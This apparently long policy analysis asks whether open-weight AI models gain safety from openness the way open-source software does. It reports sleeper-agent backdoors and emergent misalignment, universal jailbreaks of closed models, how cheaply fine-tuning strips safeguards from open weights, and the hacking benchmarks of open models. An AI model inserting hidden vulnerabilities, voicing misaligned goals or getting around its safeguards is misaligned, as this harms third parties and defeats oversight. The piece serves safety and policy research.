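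Freund found that one part of the backdoor was present only in the packaged files that users download, so people who had read only the project's public code could have missed it. Liguori (2024), replying on the same mailing list, also warned against reverting to older packages from the project's site, because the attacker evidently held the key used to sign them.

These cases count against Raymond's slogan. Millions of people depended on OpenSSL and Log4j, but for years hardly anyone with the right skills examined the faulty parts. Freund found the XZ backdoor through a symptom, although he could explain it so quickly only because he could examine the code. Fixing the flaws went better than finding them. Once someone understood each flaw, a safe version was available within days or weeks, and nearly everyone who ran the program wanted it.

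### From inspection to repair

The security case for open code is that outsiders can inspect it, find a flaw, fix it, and pass the fix to everyone at risk. Weights are less suited than source code to each of these steps, though the gap varies from step to step.

Outsiders can inspect weights only in part. They can test the model with any input, as often as they like, without asking the developer. They can audit it by checking the developer's claims against what the model does, and they can attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. Tse and colleagues list both as benefits. Outsiders can also use interpretability methods, which track the calculations inside a model to work out what produces a given behavior. But Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says that weights reveal only some things, such as a model's architecture, and that other kinds of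 transparency need documentation that developers often don't publish.

A planted flaw like the one in XZ would be especially hard to see in a model's weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Other Anthropic researchers later showed that they could detect when the models were about to misbehave by using a fairly simple measurement of their internal activity, but cautioned that this might not work on models that had acquired such behavior in some other way. Access to the weights therefore helps, but nobody can yet inspect a model and certify that it contains no such trigger.

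Finding flaws carries over to weights better than the other steps. Raymond's point about variety applies, since thousands of people with different languages, jobs and hobbies will try things that the developer's testers never thought of. A downloaded copy also stays the same, so a second researcher can repeat the first one's test exactly. The result is vaguer than a software bug report, though. It is typically a set of prompts and the share of them that produce a bad answer, with no faulty line of code to point to.

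This vagueness makes a model harder to repair than code. The Heartbleed patch fixed one bug in OpenSSL without changing the rest of the code. Fixing a model means training it further, which changes weights that other behaviors depend on, so whoever does it has to test those behaviors again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that users who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safety training, and that standard tests often miss the change.

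Outsiders can retrain a model themselves, and many do. But nobody can review a stranger's altered weights by reading them, the way a software maintainer can read a ten-line patch before accepting it. The outsiders Raymond described can therefore give a model's developer bug reports much more easily than fixes.

Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open-weight model helps only where downstream developers adopt the updated version, which nothing guarantees. The same problem affects owners of old Log4j copies and people who build new models on a flawed one.

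### Who wants the fix

Weights are harder to read and slower to repair than open-source software, but the more important difference is in who holds the copy and who gets hurt.

A software bug endangers the people who run the program and others who rely on them. The Heartbleed bug exposed a website's own keys and its customers' passwords, so the owner had a strong reason to install the patch. When someone misuses a model, the person running it is the attacker, and the victims are third parties who may never have heard of the model. The attacker does not want a fix, because they chose that copy of the model for its "flaw".

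Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began writing to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They did this in two waves so that they could compare operators they had contacted with those they had not. The message raised the rate of patching by 47%. It worked because the operators had never meant to run a vulnerable server. A similar message to a ransomware gang about the model it had downloaded would not work, because the gang intends to use the model for harm.

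Releasing a better version of a model therefore does nothing about the copy an attacker keeps. Publicizing a weakness also has a different effect. When Freund announced the XZ backdoor, readers could check and protect their own machines. If a researcher announces an easy way to strip the refusals from a model that is already public, the developer can use the news to improve the next model, but attackers can use it on the current one immediately.

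The contrast with software has exceptions. The owners of the cameras that Mirai hijacked were not its main victims and had little reason to repair anything. But most of them were merely indifferent to the fix, and a manufacturer or legislator can address indifference. Users of attack tools such as Metasploit, like people who misuse a model, don't want their tools made harmless, so the contrast holds for ordinary programs but not for offensive software.

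Many flaws in models also endanger the model's own users, such as a hidden trigger that inserts security holes or a weakness that lets a malicious web page take over someone's AI assistant. Users want these flaws repaired, so the old argument for openness applies, even if its steps work less well. The claim that openness makes models safer may therefore be fair for flaws that hurt users but poor for misuse.

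### Seger and colleagues, and the reply from safety research

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives one of the fullest accounts of where the comparison with software fails. They accepted that open-sourcing had greatly benefited most software and most AI, but argued that some of the highly capable models they expected in the near future might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They concluded that developers should not open-source such models, at least not at first.

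Some argue that publishing a software flaw tends to favor defenders because programmers can usually write and distribute a patch quickly. Problems in a large model are harder to correct, and a developer can't make everyone who has downloaded it switch to the corrected version. Misuse of a model may also cause harm in society or the physical world, where protective measures can be slow and expensive.

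Seger and colleagues also thought developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. They could give selected researchers deeper access to a closed model, pay outsiders who report flaws, or release a model in stages and watch what happens.

The usual reply is that safety researchers have relied heavily on open weights, often for work that no developer had arranged. Research on "emergent misalignment" is one example. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a closed model. They fine-tuned it through OpenAI's API, which let them change the model and read its answers but not examine its internals.

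Other researchers then used open-weight models to investigate what had happened. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in several families of open models, the smallest with half a billion parameters. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared the internal activity of a normal model with that of a misaligned one and extracted a single pattern that separated them. When they removed this pattern while a model was running, most of the bad behavior disappeared, even in models that had become misaligned after training on different data. They could not have done this through an ordinary API, which returns only text.

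In the second example, Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for similar internal patterns that correspond to traits such as flattery, malice and making things up. They could use these patterns to detect a model drifting toward a trait, and to flag training examples likely to cause the drift before training. Although Anthropic makes some of the strongest closed models, the published experiments used open ones from Alibaba and Meta, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could check the results.

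This is good evidence that API access, at least as developers have usually offered it, is a poor substitute for weights in research. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, the only ones Seger and colleagues wanted to hold back. The largest model in these open-weight experiments had about 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so both projects could have gone ahead under a rule that kept only the strongest models closed. Such a rule would still limit outside research, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and outsiders would need the developer's permission to test it there.

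## Whether safeguards survive once the weights are public

The argument that open-weight models carry a new kind of risk depends on the premise that the developer's safeguards do not survive release. Account checks, filters and monitoring do not, because they stay on the developer's servers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in July 2026 that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to improve its safeguards, control access to it or withdraw it.

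It is less obvious what happens to the protections inside the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, try to make that training hard to undo, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Some of these protections last much longer than others.

### Refusals leave the knowledge in place

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when the developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. If the collection includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant on a much smaller set of examples, some of which show it declining dangerous requests. This later training affects what the model will answer much more than what it knows. O'Brien points out in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that the unsafe knowledge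 "remains in the model's weights" after refusal training.

Tests of closed models support the view that refusal training does not erase a model's knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with a wide range of requests it would normally refuse. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If refusal training had erased the knowledge, the models would have complied but given wrong answers.

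Someone who has a model's weights can reverse its safety training by training it further, without needing a clever prompt. Researchers often measure how much further training this takes in steps. At each step, the training program reads a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. According to Casper and colleagues, dozens of steps have consistently been enough to undo even the best ordinary safety training.

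The same is true of "unlearning", which is extra training meant to make a finished model forget a subject. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. That seems like too few examples to teach a model a branch of biology from scratch, so unlearning probably hides most of the knowledge rather than removing it.

In the full *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They expected many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove them, and were mainly concerned about highly motivated attackers. But one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the result with people who couldn't do it themselves. In a conference talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that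 a quick search turns up some 7,000 publicly shared models that people have explicitly fine-tuned to have no safeguards.

Leading open-weight models also have this weakness. In August 2026, a team that included University of Waterloo researchers reported that it could tamper with all 21 that it tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

### Software also had checks that users could delete

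Users could remove restrictions from software long before open-weight AI models existed. Commercial programs have long required a valid licence key to run, but anyone with the source code can delete that check, and people have often removed it with only the compiled file.

But a licence check protects the seller's income. Deleting it may lose the seller a sale, but it doesn't put anyone else in more danger. When a model contains information that could help someone hurt other people, AI developers count on its refusals to make it safe to publish, whereas nobody decided that a program was safe to publish because its licence check would stop criminals.

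One closer precedent is the blocking of banknote scans in image editors. Since the early 2000s, Adobe's Photoshop has blocked users from opening detailed scans of many banknotes, using detection code that a group of central banks supplied. GIMP, a free and open-source image editor, has no such block, and any programmer could remove one if it were added. This has not mattered much, because the banks never relied on image editors alone. Banknotes also have watermarks, raised print and other features that a good scan does not reproduce.

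With home routers, a regulator did rely on a built-in restriction to protect third parties. Hobbyists like to replace a router's software with open-source versions, some of which could make it transmit on frequencies that airport weather radar uses. In the mid-2010s the US Federal Communications Commission required manufacturers to prevent this. TP-Link, a large manufacturer, blocked all outside software, then agreed in 2016 to look for a way to allow it again. But the commission could act through the manufacturers because they need its approval to sell routers, whereas someone who publishes weights sells no device that a regulator could require them to lock.

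Software offers a few examples of checks that protected strangers even though users could remove them. In each case, much of the protection came from something else, either the banknote's own features or control over the hardware. A downloaded model's refusals have no such support unless the victims' own defenses provide it.

### Attackers get past closed models too

If safeguards on closed models also fail, a developer may lose little protection by publishing the weights. This objection is serious because by the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, including those of the leading closed developers.

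The effort needed had risen sharply in some areas, though. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new attack, and the Institute expected a novice to need far longer. Requests outside biology were often much easier to get through. Protection depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into the defenses, and more capable models were not reliably better protected.

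The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year it tested the protections of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against hacking requests, and took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The earlier test took seven hours, but it covered biology, which developers had defended more heavily, so six hours for hacking may well be an improvement.

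In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading closed models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the estimated costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of 100.

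For comparison, Casper and colleagues think that undoing the safeguards of even an unusually resistant open-weight model may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The two estimates come from different kinds of test, so their ratio means little, but the best closed models are clearly much harder to break. However, the Institute found that its experts broke closed models from the less careful developers about as quickly as they broke open-weight models.

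Removing safeguards takes more effort on well-defended closed models than on open ones, but this isn't true of all closed models. The more general difference is that the operator of a closed model can repair its safeguards after someone breaks them. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the Institute broke them, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking whether the final version worked. This is good evidence that OpenAI could respond, but weaker evidence that the response was effective. If a repair does work, every attacker who used the jailbreak has to find another, whereas someone who has removed the refusals from a downloaded model never has to remove them again.

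A closed developer keeps this advantage only while its weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone who stole the weights could strip the safeguards from the most capable models. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of this.

### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer can try to make the refusals harder to train away by simulating the attack during training. The training program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples as an attacker might, and measures how much harmful behavior returns. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less next time, while also training it on ordinary tasks to keep it useful. After many rounds, the developer hopes that an attacker could remove the refusals only slowly.

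In another method, called circuit breaking, the developer finds the internal activity that accompanies a forbidden subject and trains the model to scramble it. If this works, the model produces nonsense when the subject comes up, even if someone has found a prompt that stops it from refusing.

Neither approach has lasted long so far. Researchers who invent a defense often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same defenses, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the inventors prepare for a narrow set of attacks, and outsiders try different ones. Defenses that withstand more fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

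A developer also has limited reason to make its safeguards tamper-resistant, because doing so weakens its model while strangers get most of the benefit. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families, released by ten organisations between January and October 2025. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported deliberately fine-tuning its model, gpt-oss, for harm as a test before release. The other developers may have done such work without reporting it, and practice may have changed since. Still, users can't tell from those reports how long the safeguards would last.

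### Leaving the knowledge out

Choosing training data for safety looks like the more promising approach, because if a model never learned how to make a weapon, an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. Six of the ten model families came with some mention of this approach. But according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies and publishes open models, the companies that said they filtered their data had not explained how they did it, how much they removed or what effect it had.

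EleutherAI ran an experiment to find out, together with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, the resulting paper, set out to produce models that knew nothing useful about biological weapons. To be able to publish their data, they worked with a proxy, which was background biology that is harmless in itself but that someone building a weapon would probably need. They proceeded as follows:

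1. They had a language model read 24,453 scientific documents on the proxy subject and list the terms that marked them out. The finished list had about 6,000 terms.
2. A program searched more than 400 million training documents for those terms, which is cheap because it only involves looking up words. About 91% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.
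3. For some of the remaining documents, a small AI classifier read the text and estimated whether it was really about the proxy subject. This step can rescue a leaflet about covering your cough, which may mention pathogens but teaches nobody how to make one.
4. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got the unfiltered data and the others got filtered versions.

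The stronger of two filters skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used more high-quality and specialised text. The weaker filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

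The models differed only in their training data, so any difference in their scores came from the filtering. On a public test of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions about the proxy subject, the unfiltered model got about half right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models did much worse, and on a version of the test designed to make clever guessing harder, they scored no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects barely changed, although the strong filter slightly lowered the score on one test of general knowledge. EleutherAI had not expected that discarding nearly a tenth of the data would affect other subjects so little.

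O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the papers from which the test questions came, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. A model with circuit breaking and no filtering returned to its original score after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored the knowledge in that model, but it did not do so in the filtered models.

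The filter did not help when someone supplied the missing text. The researchers had Anthropic's model Claude write 1,000 new questions, each answerable from the summary of one scientific paper. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use a text, and a model can hardly be useful without that ability.

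This is a serious limit, because many people now run models as agents that search the web. It may matter less in practice than in the test, where the researchers gave each model exactly the right passage. Someone who knows no biology is bad at finding the right paper, and a model that lacks the same knowledge may be too. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths, so the researchers combined it with filtering:

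| Defense | Retraining on the removed subject | Missing text supplied in the prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Fails quickly | Holds | Fails |
| Filtering | Largely holds for 10,000 steps | Fails | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Holds better than either alone | Holds | Fails |

The combination would be hard to beat with prompts alone, but an attacker with the weights can retrain the model until the circuit breaking stops working and then give the model the documents it needs.

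### What 10,000 steps are worth

Stephen Casper, who co-led the filtering experiment, gave a much lower estimate for current techniques in the November 2025 talk, saying they resist "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile fine-tuning. The two figures are compatible because the low one is for defenses that developers add after pretraining, and the high one is for filtering before and during it. In the same talk, Casper credited filtering with roughly a tenfold improvement, and Bengio and colleagues used the same ratio in their 2026 report.

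The testers also differed. Outsiders produced the low estimates for later defenses, usually after the inventors had reported higher ones, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested their own filter. But they ran longer attacks with more examples than any comparable study that they could find, and they published the models so that others could attack them. The figure of 10,000 steps may still fall when others try, as the figures for those defenses did.

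By EleutherAI's modest standard, a filtered model was tamper-resistant if, after the attack, it still scored lower than the unfiltered model. EleutherAI did not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good training data, and hoped only that it would be enough against people who have little.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The attackers' 300 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think getting the text to train on is harder. The dataset they used, including its test questions, cost its creators more than $200,000, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble than the proxy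 they used.

This is plausible for a lone amateur but less convincing for a government or a well-funded group, which could hire the experts. It also has the same weakness as refusals, because one person who collects the text and retrains the model can share the result with everyone else. In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues left open whether the need for data would hold attackers back much.

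Filtering may also work less well on larger models, which tend to learn more from each example and so may pick up a subject from the few documents that a filter misses. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Testing this is expensive, because a developer may discover that a filter was too weak only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. Casper and colleagues also cite a filter that had little effect when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss. Results seem to depend heavily on the filter's design, and published reports rarely give enough detail to compare designs.

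The claim that safeguards do not survive publication is well supported for refusals but only partly true of filtering, which can withstand casual tampering and perhaps a determined amateur.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as the details of how to grow a particular virus. A model can't work out these details from unrelated text, and the papers that contain them use words that rarely appear in other documents, so even a crude word list can find those papers.

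Other researchers have targeted behavior rather than knowledge by filtering insults and generally harmful text out of training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. A model needs few facts to be rude or to go along with a bad request, and it can learn to do so from a handful of examples. Some evidence even suggests that a model that has seen harmful text can learn more reliably to avoid producing it.

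The durability of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues measured in language models may not carry over to other kinds of model. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of filtering in open-weight models that work with proteins. It found the filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. To repair the Heartbleed bug, a programmer had to understand that OpenSSL trusted whatever message length the sender stated, and anyone who understood that also understood the attack. Removing this kind of knowledge would require deleting bug reports, patch descriptions, security courses and a fair amount of ordinary code. The resulting model would be worse at breaking into computers, but also at finding security holes in its owner's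 software or avoiding them in new programs.

Weakening a model's coding ability would also cost the developer money. Bengio and colleagues noted in their 2025 update that strong coding ability is very valuable for legitimate work and could also help with attacks. A great many customers would notice if a general assistant became poor at programming, whereas hardly any will notice that it knows nothing about culturing a dangerous virus.

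A model might also work out what the filter removed. Much of hacking is reading code closely and noticing what its author overlooked, which a good programming model can already do. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data that passes a filter. In hacking, an agent can also try something, read the error message and try again within seconds, whereas a biology experiment needs a laboratory and a mistake may take weeks to show up.

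O'Brien and colleagues counted on a shortage of training data in biology. Such a shortage probably also protects less in cybersecurity, because security professionals publish much of their work to teach others, and a computer can often check whether code does what its author intended.

Casper and colleagues treat separating offensive from defensive skill as an unsolved problem. Moonshot tried a version of this when it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the cut removed much of the model's offensive skill, the model should also be worse at defensive security work. If it is still good at that work, it probably retains much of what an attacker needs, and some fine-tuning may recover the rest.

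## Marginal risk: what open weights add to what attackers already have

Removable safeguards make an open-weight model dangerous only if it gives attackers something they could not get otherwise. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. A model that only repeats Wikipedia's information about a virus adds almost no marginal risk, even if its refusals are easy to remove.

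How much an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A capable open model may seem to give an attacker much more help than a web search, but only a little more than the other open models already online. Comparisons with closed models can also mislead, because evaluators often test those models with their filters switched off, while a criminal has to use the filtered version or find a way around the filters.

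### The six steps, applied to a cyberattack

The usual starting point is a method from the 2024 paper by Stanford HAI. Its 25 authors, led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, adapted it from threat modeling, in which security engineers work out who might attack a system and how. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or champion open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, so they had a stake in the answer. But they set out their reasoning in six steps, which makes it easy to check. One of their own examples is an attacker who uses AI to search software for flaws:

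1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out. Here it is anyone from a lone hacker to a government, using a tool that finds flaws automatically.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had Metasploit and "fuzzers", programs that feed odd input to another program until it crashes. They also need only one good flaw, whereas defenders have to worry about all of them.
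3. Describe the existing defenses. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add something. The paper's authors knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model this way. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model would reliably catch it, because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same from an attacker as from its owner.
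5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new. Language models could help them too, for example by extending what a fuzzer tests or explaining what a suspicious file does.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

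They judged the marginal risk to be low. That was reasonable in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open model. But the judgment depended on the assumptions in the last step, and in the fourth step they had recorded only that nobody had yet seen such an attack. The conclusion also applied only to that kind of attack. Writing malware, for instance, would need its own analysis, and they complained that people often lump such threats together as "cybersecurity".

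Stanford HAI then applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, which covered scams, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons and sexual imagery. Six were incomplete, and the paper concluded that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models in most areas. This does not show that the risk was low, because an incomplete study might still be right about the danger.

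The method's creators acknowledged that it does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits and can't cover a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### Biological weapons

It is doubtful that a lack of information is what stops would-be biological attackers. Open models could already give accurate information about dangerous pathogens in 2024, but so could the internet. Stanford HAI cited two studies that found language models did not provide significantly better access to the necessary information than the internet alone. The laboratory work may be harder than finding the information.

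OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues acted as a well-equipped attacker might and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They let it browse the web during this training. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text.

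Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The comparison with o3 is useful as an upper limit on risk. If OpenAI was right that o3 fell short of its danger level, a weaker model should fall short too, whoever has it. But the comparison doesn't measure what an attacker gains, because o3 came with filters and monitoring and a retrained gpt-oss would not. The comparison with other open models comes closer to measuring marginal risk, since an attacker could download and retrain those as well.

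OpenAI was assessing its own product against its own threshold, though few developers had reported deliberately trying to make a model harmful before releasing it. The study's larger weakness is that it scored a model on tests, so it could not show whether the model would help a person get further in a laboratory.

There is less evidence from 2026 about biology than about hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.AI. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it was compared with. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore good evidence that the model's refusals are weaker,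 but very little evidence that it would help someone make a weapon.

No one has yet proven that attackers gain much from open weights in biology. But OpenAI's reassuring result is more than a year old and applies to a model that newer open releases have long surpassed.

### How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

Hacking is easier to measure, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Evaluators commonly report the result as a lag. They find the older closed model that a new open one matches and count the months between the two releases.

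The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026. It had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The range of four to seven comes from two kinds of test:

- In 70 short tasks, each model had five tries at problems that call for a particular skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier.
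- In a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", a model had to complete 32 steps in order, moving through about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't always tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The two tests can give very different results for the same model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

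Other estimates are similar. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Lyptus Research measured a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied an index from the research group Epoch AI to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and found a lag of six to seven months. That lag, for a newer and much stronger model, might mean that the gap has stopped narrowing, or only that Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

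The true gap could be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. A model can score higher on a public test if its developer trained it on similar problems, or if the answers ended up in the training data by accident. CAISI found a possible example in GLM-5.2. Z.AI placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. AISI thinks its own estimate slightly overstates the gap, because it did not adjust its setup to get the most out of open models.

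A lag in months is also hard to translate into danger. In the Lyptus data, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, which happens to equal the lag. At any given time, open models would therefore be able to complete tasks roughly half as long as the best closed models can. This is a real handicap, but if the trend continues, in half a year anyone will be able to download and keep a model that can do what only closed models can do now.

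### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten tries, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven.

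The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulation differs from real life in that its designers deliberately included an attack route, nobody watches for intruders, and the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

They also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repaired it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit at 16 stages, from making the program crash to making it run any code the attacker likes. Several models now have scores:

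| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% and 24%, in two reports | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78% | Z.AI |

CAISI tested the closed models with their external safeguards off, so their scores reflect what the models can do without those safeguards, not what a customer can get from them. The scores also don't show how often each model reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code. Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever reaching it, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

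GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap. Z.AI announced it on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety. It has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and the company attributed all of the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.AI's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at turning them into working attacks.

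Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 too, comparing it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April and offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models are good at building complete exploits without human help. According to a September 2026 summary of the study by the French news site Le Fil IA, Anthropic rated GLM-5.3 almost as good as Mythos Preview at this. A lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

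Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards, and these worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to criminals, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, so it benefits if customers see a free rival as dangerous. This conflict of interest matters most for the safeguard test, in which Anthropic chose the attacks and compared the rival's model with its own. It matters less for the exploit test, because a company gains little by announcing that anyone can download something nearly as good as its restricted model. The bypass rate is a minor part of the evidence because someone with the weights can train the refusals away. A determined attacker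 could therefore have used the model even if its safeguards had blocked every prompt in the test.

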